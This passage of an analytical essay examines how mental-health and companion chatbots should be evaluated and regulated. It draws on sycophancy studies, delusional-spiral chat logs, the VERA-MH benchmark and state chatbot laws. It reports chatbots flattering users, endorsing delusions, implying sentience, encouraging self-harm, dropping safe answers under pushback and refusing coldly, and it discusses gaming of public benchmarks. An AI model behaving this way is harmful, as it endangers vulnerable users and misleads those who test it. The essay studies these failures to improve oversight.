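The experiment suggests that people come to depend more on AI, but not that they withdraw from others. Three weeks may be too short for people to drop their friends. However, the effects may be smaller in everyday use, because Ibrahim and colleagues picked dilemmas in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. In a four-week study of 981 people that Peart and colleagues describe, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but this may be because lonely people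 use chatbots more.

Users may not protect themselves from sycophancy, because many of them like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that tunes its chatbot to users' preferences could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

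Dependence can also develop without anyone choosing it. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal problems. One couldn't remember how this had begun and noticed it only after a conversation upset them. Some worried about dependence and one-sided validation but kept using the chatbots, often because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Because the researchers recruited regular users, the study can't show how common these experiences are.

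Escalation is clearest in extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in having invented faster-than-light travel. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

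More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Romance may not be the cause, because the most absorbed users may have been more likely both to become romantic and to keep talking.

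The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings somewhat more often (in 66.2% of these cases) than it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help (56.4%). In 9.9% of cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the percentages apply only to such cases. No one can tell from the logs how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

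### What tests of single replies miss

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single requests involving clear risk, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. Peart and colleagues report that the company's figures for whole conversations about suicide and self-harm were 56% and 86%. The older model would have seemed almost as safe as the newer one if only single replies had been tested.

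Part of the drop is arithmetic. Morrin's article suggests that the conversations had about 15 turns. If every reply had an independent 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance that all 15 were would be

0.986¹⁵ ≈ 0.81,

and at 97.2% it would be 0.65. More opportunities for error could therefore account for all of Opus 4.5's drop and most of Opus 4.1's. The messages in the two tests also differed, so this is only a rough guide.

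Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, argues in *JMIR Mental Health* that counting mistakes is not enough, because risk often builds gradually as a user becomes more certain of a belief, sleeps less, sees fewer people and thinks about little but the chatbot. This can happen even when no single message seems unsafe. Evaluators should therefore judge whole conversations, and record when warning signs first appear and whether the chatbot keeps trying to help. Medical schools already assess trainee doctors on entire interviews with actors.

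Many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns, but harmful exchanges can run to hundreds over days or weeks, so longer tests would help. Even a complete transcript may not reveal a user's state of mind, because people in very different states can write similar things. Morrin suggests also asking users how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to keep chatting, and then finding out how they slept. In the invented example, the most useful question might be whether the young woman ever answered her friend's texts.

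Morrin also warns developers against ending a conversation abruptly when someone mentions suicide, comparing this to a therapist walking out of the room. No direct evidence yet shows how much harm these abrupt endings do. But people who contact crisis lines often improve while someone is supporting them, which is a reason to hand a user over to human help before the chatbot stops.

### Too much empathy or too little skill?

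People who want to judge helpers by how they relate to clients can reply that none of these failures comes from too much empathy. A friend who agrees with everything isn't especially empathic. On Wednesday, an empathic chatbot would have asked about those texts, perhaps by writing, "Answering sounds like a lot when you're this tired. What do her messages say?" That is just as warm as the original reply and might have led the young woman to notice that her friend misses her.

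The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this. Their three chatbots had the same instructions on tone but differed in how they responded to users' views, so the differences between the groups probably came from the chatbots' agreement with users rather than their friendliness. Anderson's film test for human helpers also measures more than warmth.

Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in practice. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed that they were vulnerable. A developer who rewards a model for sounding caring may also teach it to agree with users, unless the training rewards tactful disagreement too.

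Challenging people takes judgement too. One of the Brown counsellors objected when a chatbot said that the counsellor's own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. Telling someone this can be cruel and wrong, but behavioural activation depends on a similar idea, that staying away from friends can keep someone depressed. Whether the challenge helps depends on how true it is, how the helper says it and how ready the client is to hear it.

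The reply's bigger weakness is that some failures come from ignorance. Suppose someone with OCD asks a chatbot whether a door handle was clean. A kind, attentive helper who knew nothing about OCD would say that it almost certainly was. But asking for reassurance can itself be a ritual, and answering may help keep the disorder going. A helper needs to know about OCD to see why reassurance is the wrong answer. Calling that knowledge a relational skill would make the relational view untestable, like the broadest lists of common factors.

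Relational skill, properly understood, would have prevented most of what went wrong in the invented conversation between the young woman and the chatbot. It might also have led the chatbot to ask on Sunday about suicide, but recognizing which answers are worrying, and deciding what to do next, takes clinical knowledge.

### Do newer models do better?

Developers can at least reduce poor replies to vulnerable users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, compliance with OpenAI's standards rose from 50% to 97% on a test of how ChatGPT handles users who are becoming emotionally dependent on it. Automated graders produced these scores, and OpenAI set the standards. But the company also tested 40-turn conversations,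 and Morrin notes that the October model stayed more stable as they grew longer, whereas the August model got worse.

Peart and colleagues ran a harder test in mid-2026. They wrote an everyday conversation in which a user sends 21 messages about things like cooking and replying to a friend, then added five remarks that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions poor sleep, little appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawing from others. The remarks came either all in the last message or one at a time over the conversation.

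Experienced mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond. They never accepted empathy alone and usually wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek support. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model met their standard.

| Model | All remarks at once | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
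| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the remarks were spread out, but most of the models seemed to treat each remark as an aside and continue with the task. This is worrying because the young woman might well mention her sleep on one day and her friends on another.

The lowest figures look worse than they are. GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, but this rarely met the support workers' standard. Peart and colleagues also graded only the final reply, so a model that had raised its concern earlier could lose marks for not repeating it. They turned off the models' reasoning and left out the instructions and filters that companies add to their products. Another Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured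 Claude, although one researcher checked 80 replies and agreed closely with its grades.

Other tests also show uneven progress. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real conversations from people who had experienced delusions and recorded how other models replied. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But newer or larger models weren't always better. Among Claude models, the share of replies that suggested a personal bond with the user rose from 13.6% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% for the larger Opus 4.7.

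When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Those earlier messages included the original chatbots' harmful replies, which may have influenced the newer models, so the same models might do better in conversations containing only their own replies.

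Pressure from users can also make a chatbot less safe. *SAFE-Teen (2026)* tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the chatbots had no special instructions for teenagers, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points if the teenager pushed back. A chatbot may therefore give a sensible answer and then abandon it because the user is unhappy, at a point where a skilled helper would need to stay both kind and firm.

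OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor when danger emerges from context rather than an explicit request, the weakness that Peart and colleagues found. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in Anthropic's chat app. Other companies that build support apps on these models write their own system prompts, so their users might not benefit.

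## What each kind of standard would catch and miss in an AI product

Suppose a company markets one of these apps for stress. The chatbot teaches breathing exercises and helps people plan their week, and it holds a million conversations a day. The young woman downloads it because she can't sleep. Two weeks later she mentions that she has stopped seeing her friends, and the chatbot starts asking about her mood and suggesting small activities that might improve it. It is now treating her for depression, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

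Suppose that 12% of the chatbot's conversations have drifted this way, and that it has three other faults. People who follow its advice on low mood recover no faster than they would have anyway. It tends to take users' side against their friends. In one conversation in 1,000, it says something seriously harmful, usually because it has missed a hint about suicide.

### A professional who answers for it

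A credential standard would make a licensed professional, such as a psychologist the company hires, responsible for the chatbot. Its effect would depend a lot on what she has to review. If the rule requires only a name, she can sign a form and never read a conversation. State bans on AI therapy are stricter, but they may not cover a product that claims only to relieve stress.

At five minutes per conversation, she can read 96 in an eight-hour day. About 12 of them will be attempts to treat depression, and she will recognise them. She will probably also notice before long that the chatbot judges people's friends harshly. Her licence gives her a reason to raise both problems, even if her employer would rather not hear about them.

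But the psychologist will come across a seriously harmful reply only about once every ten days, and in that time the chatbot will have given 10,000 of them. One salary pays for her review, whereas reading every reply would take thousands of professionals. She also can't tell from reading whether the advice works, since many people with low mood recover whatever anyone tells them.

### A treatment with a trial behind it

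A technique standard would make the company define what the chatbot treats and how, check that the chatbot delivers that treatment as defined, and test it in a trial. The company would say that the chatbot treats stress, and a trial might show that its breathing exercises reduce it. The chatbot would then pass without anyone examining what it does for depression.

Fidelity checks could prevent this if raters read ordinary users' conversations as well as those from the trial. A rater who opens a session on breathing and finds a list of activities for low mood will mark it as a departure from the manual. The company would then have to stop the chatbot from offering such lists, or write a programme for depression and test that. The manual should allow for good departures, such as dropping the breathing exercise to ask about suicide.

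A trial is the best way to identify the useless advice. The smaller the benefit it has to detect, the more people it needs. About 200 people would be enough to detect the average effect of CBT chatbots on depression, but detecting the smallest difference that matters to patients would take 548. At a guessed $2,000 per participant for recruitment, assessment and follow-up, the larger trial would cost about $1.1 million. It might also take a year or more, and the company could be using a different model by the end.

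The harmful replies could still go undetected in a trial. If the 274 people in the chatbot group had 30 conversations each, we would expect about eight such replies in 8,220 conversations. But researchers often exclude people with suicidal thoughts from these trials, the very people whose hints the chatbot misses.

### Conversations that raters score

A behaviour standard would have raters score how the chatbot treats people. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of this kind from Spring Health, a mental healthcare company. The test covers only how a chatbot responds to people who may be suicidal.

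One language model plays the user, the chatbot replies, and another model judges the conversation. The simulated users follow 100 personas that clinicians helped create. Thirty have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. They also differ in age, isolation and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told them to write in character and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful.

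The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. They cover five things:

- whether the chatbot detects possible risk;
- whether it asks clear questions to confirm the risk;
- whether it guides the user to human help;
- whether it is supportive, without validating harmful ideas;
- whether it respects the limits of AI, for instance by not encouraging people to rely on it instead of other people.

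For each, the judge rates the conversation as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. As on the ENACT scale for lay helpers, one serious failure is enough for the lowest rating.

The fourth item is the most clearly relational. A chatbot does well if it collaborates with users and validates their feelings appropriately, and badly if it shames them or agrees with them in ways that could reinforce harm. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) also named empathy as a target, but none of the five items is called empathy. The bigger gap is that the judge stops when it finds no sign of suicide risk. If the young woman said only that a friend had cancelled dinner, VERA-MH wouldn't rate the chatbot's reply, however sycophantic it was.

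Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version of the test against human judgement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. This agreement is good, but all the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same scoring guide. They had mixed opinions of how realistic the simulated users seemed. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

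Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one company's chatbot with VERA-MH at about $220 in May 2026, roughly a five-thousandth of the guessed cost of the depression trial. But they designed VERA-MH to measure safety, not efficacy, so the stress chatbot would pass despite its useless advice. It would also pass despite drifting into treating depression, as long as it was kind and responded well to signs of risk.

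### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the chatbot gives a harmful reply in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the chatbot would have to complete about 3,000 conversations without a harmful reply. At VERA-MH's price of about $1.10 per conversation, that would cost about $3,300. A clinician who spent 15 minutes on each conversation would need about 750 hours.

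A chatbot that barely met this standard could still have up to 1,000 harmful conversations out of a million each day. To lower that limit to ten, the regulator would have to require a rate below one in 100,000. Showing that a chatbot met that requirement would take about 300,000 test conversations with no harmful ones and cost about $330,000.

Good chatbots would sometimes fail the test. A chatbot whose true rate is one in 10,000, a tenth of the regulator's limit, still has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in 3,000 conversations. The regulator could decide in advance to allow one harmful reply, but would then need about 4,750 conversations. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful replies, a test that finds none shows only that the true rate is below about one in 800.

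Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find missed hints of suicide. Suppose that 1% of the stress chatbot's conversations contain such a hint and that nearly all its harmful replies occur in them. It would then mishandle about one hint in ten. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 30 with a hint and three harmful replies. VERA-MH uses only 200 conversations, but 180 are with personas at some risk, so the same failure rate would produce about 18 harmful replies. A regulator should therefore test risky conversations separately.

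Even if a test found no harmful replies in 180 risky conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The stress chatbot has 10,000 such conversations a day, so up to 170 of them could include a harmful reply. This assumes that real people are no harder to help than simulated ones.

### Training to the score

The main weakness of behaviour standards is that developers can train a chatbot to pass the test without making it much better for real users. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that VERA-MH's personas are public and fixed, so a developer could tune a chatbot to them. The judge also identifies the exact question a chatbot failed, which helps developers fix the fault but also shows them what to train for if they only want to pass.

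Some of this training would help, because a chatbot that learns to ask simulated users about suicide will probably ask real users more often. But it may learn only how the personas hint at suicide and overlook other hints, such as the young woman's remark that nobody would miss her. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of risky conversations before training, and afterwards fails in 2% of those with the public personas but 15% of those with everyone else. Its published failure rate would have fallen by 90%, although its failure rate with everyone else had fallen by only 25%.

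A company can also get a better score without any training. VERA-MH generates new conversations on every run, so results vary. If a chatbot has a 20% chance of reaching some pass mark on each run, ten runs would cost $2,200 and give it an 89% chance of passing at least once. Belli and colleagues warn that companies could cherry-pick results in this way unless someone independent verifies them.

Hidden test cases help with both problems. An outside body could write its own personas, run the test itself and publish the first result. In the example above, 200 hidden conversations would produce about 30 failures, compared with four for the public personas, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But the chatbot's developer receives every message the personas send, so each persona stays secret only until its first use, and clinicians would have to keep writing new ones.

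Longer simulations would catch slower failures. Morrin describes SIM-VAIL, which simulates users who each have one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or avoiding something. The judge scores every turn, which shows when a conversation starts to go wrong. But the conversations last at most ten turns, while the stress chatbot talks to the young woman for weeks. VERA-MH starts each conversation afresh, so it can't detect these slower failures either. A better test would have the simulated user come back every day for a month to a chatbot that remembers her, and record when the chatbot first takes her side against a friend. At VERA-MH's price, 100 such users would cost about $3,300, and somewhat more if the conversations grew longer as the chatbot's memory filled.

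Simulations can't show what happens to real people. Morrin suggests that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes and that researchers link transcripts, with users' consent, to health records on hospital admissions, medication and self-harm. Researchers could also compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy. Detecting rare harms takes very large comparisons. If one user in 1,000 seriously self-harmed each year with one version and two in 1,000 with another, researchers would need about 23,500 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few clinical trials are that large, but a popular app could have enough users. It would be harder to protect such sensitive records and to make sure the company published the result even if it was bad.

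Companies should also repeat the tests after every update. The stress company rents its model, so its supplier could change how the chatbot behaves, and the change could easily go unnoticed in an overall score. When Keeman and Keeman combined six measures into a single trust score for three OpenAI models, the score rose only from 9.07 for the oldest model to 9.20 for the newest, even though the newer models recognized crises better and gave riskier advice. A regulator should therefore set a separate minimum for each measure, because good crisis detection doesn't make up for dangerous advice.

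The test can also change. Belli and colleagues point out that the models that play the user and the judge may change without notice. If a chatbot's score falls between May and October, the judge may have become stricter. Having the new judge score the May conversations again would help settle this.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

Lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots' behaviour, mostly through laws on companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All of them require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to direct those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's law has been in force since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

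*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the laws of California, Oregon and Washington. Oregon's law goes furthest on suicide because it requires the company to use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number. Washington's law also covers eating disorders.

The stress chatbot would probably count as a companion in California and Washington. Oregon's definition is narrower, applying only if the system remembers the user, keeps up a personal dialogue and asks unprompted questions about emotional topics. The company might avoid the Oregon law by stopping its chatbot from asking how people are. That would be perverse, because a good helper who had suggested ringing a friend would ask the next week how it went.

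Companies must also publish or report how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out how many users needed a referral. Two chatbots might each refer 10,000 suicidal users in a year, though one has 11,000 such users and the other has 100,000. A company could also raise its count by showing a crisis line to everyone who mentions a bad day.

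The relational rules are prohibitions, mostly about minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a House version of the bill, lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", and Gluck's chart shows the same eight in the final law. They include praising minors excessively to make them attached, encouraging them to withdraw from friends or family, and acting hurt when they want to leave. Oregon bars similar behaviour. But none of the three laws requires a chatbot to check that it has understood someone or to disagree tactfully, or requires anyone to rate conversations for either. The laws offer a 26-year-old little beyond disclosure and crisis referral.

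Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objects that standards such as "excessive praise" are subjective and would leave companies guessing what they may do. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but regulators can make subjective terms clearer. After practising with detailed criteria, the clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed fairly well on matters of judgement, including what counts as appropriate validation. A state could publish a few hundred scored conversations to show companies where raters draw the line.

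### California's SB 1119 and independent audits

California has gone further for children. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Companies that let under-18s use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from doing certain things with them. Several are relational:

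- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about health or safety concerns;
- discouraging breaks.

If the young woman were 16, the chatbot might well break these rules by saying it was glad she felt understood and promising to be around whenever she needed it. The law also restricts technique by barring a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The stress chatbot could therefore teach a 16-year-old to breathe slowly but couldn't treat her depression.

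Adults may benefit indirectly. A company must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. One that would rather not ask for ages might protect everyone, and the 26-year-old would then get a less flattering chatbot too.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, companies must assess its risks to children. If they use only public benchmarks, they have to explain why they did no other tests. That should discourage them from training chatbots just to score well on those benchmarks, but only mildly, because the law doesn't specify what counts as a good explanation.

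The first independent audit is due by January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and audits are then due every two years. The auditor reports on whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how it tested its safeguards. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't explicitly require auditors to rate any conversations. A company could therefore get a good report for having thorough policies and following them, even if its chatbot still flatters teenagers.

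A company must get a new audit before releasing an update only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, so a company that overlooked a new danger wouldn't need one. Parents will see only a high-level summary of each audit, so they may find it hard to compare products. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so the stress company would probably be exempt until then.

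California also regulates who may audit. Under AB 1405, anyone doing the audits it covers must register with the state from 2029, and they can't audit a company if a financial or business interest would compromise their independence. WilmerHale counts California as the third state to set up a framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. These rules are a mild form of credential for auditors, but the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions independence, objectivity and integrity, not clinical knowledge. An auditor without that knowledge can check whether a crisis policy exists, but may not notice that a reassuring reply is making a teenager's OCD worse.

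According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought a similar bill, AB 2023, didn't go far enough, according to the Assembly's analysis of that bill. Exempting smaller companies from audits addresses the complaint about startups, but it gives their users less protection, even though a bad reply is just as dangerous to a child when a small company built the chatbot.

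### Combining the three by level of risk

Since each kind of standard misses faults that another would catch, regulators could use all three and require more as the risk rises. This is one way to do it:

| What the chatbot does | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Talks with people who may confide in it, including general-purpose assistants | Claim no licence; direct people in crisis to human help; pass hidden conversation tests after each update |
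| Treats a particular problem, whether or not anyone planned it | All of the above, plus a defined treatment, fidelity checks and a trial |
| Diagnoses people, or treats severe illness or people at risk of suicide | All of the above, plus a licensed clinician who follows each case and can step in |

The level would depend on what the chatbot does, not on how the company describes it. An auditor who sampled 1,000 of the stress chatbot's conversations would find about 120 in which it treated depression, and could estimate the true share at between 10% and 14%. The company would then have to run a trial or limit the chatbot to stress. Conversation tests would still check whether the chatbot missed hints of suicide, and the trial would show whether its advice on low mood worked.

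A threshold based on the share of conversations can be misleading for general-purpose assistants, though. Suppose the stress chatbot treats 120,000 people for depression. If only 0.5% of a general assistant's 100 million users used it this way, it would treat 500,000. A threshold based on the number of people would include the assistant, but its maker is unlikely to run a separate trial for every problem that users bring up. The maker might find it easier to have the assistant refuse to discuss low mood, and many people with nobody else to talk to would lose something that helps them. So the conversation tests would also have to count cold refusals as failures, as was done by the psychologists who accused a chatbot of abandoning its user.

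Assigning a product to a level is also hard when the danger depends on the person and can change within minutes. If one conversation about suicide moved a chatbot to the highest level, every popular chatbot would need clinicians on hand. A more workable rule would let a lower-level chatbot respond kindly, ask about suicide and stay with the person until human help takes over, but not treat them. This works only if the chatbot detects the danger, so even the lowest level includes conversation tests.

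Auditors would also need access to private conversations. People may confide less if they know a stranger might read what they write, and removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. Software could do most of the reading and show auditors only a small sample from users who had agreed to it. But people who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may be especially likely to refuse.

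The stress company could afford a few thousand dollars for conversation tests after each update, but a million-dollar trial might put it out of business. The cost of authorisation may have contributed to the closure of Woebot's app. If the stress company closed, its users might turn to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting a promising product stay on sale during its trial if it had passed the safety tests. They could also pay for part of the trial, since other developers would learn from the results.

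The most serious objection is that no one has yet shown that people do better with chatbots that score higher on tests such as VERA-MH. An official pass mark could give a false impression of safety and encourage companies to improve the wrong behaviour. Regulators can still forbid obvious failures, such as describing suicide methods to someone in despair, without waiting for more research. The objection is stronger for subtler behaviour, such as warmth or tactful disagreement. For this, regulators could begin by publishing scores without a pass mark, and set one only when follow-up studies show which scores go with better outcomes.
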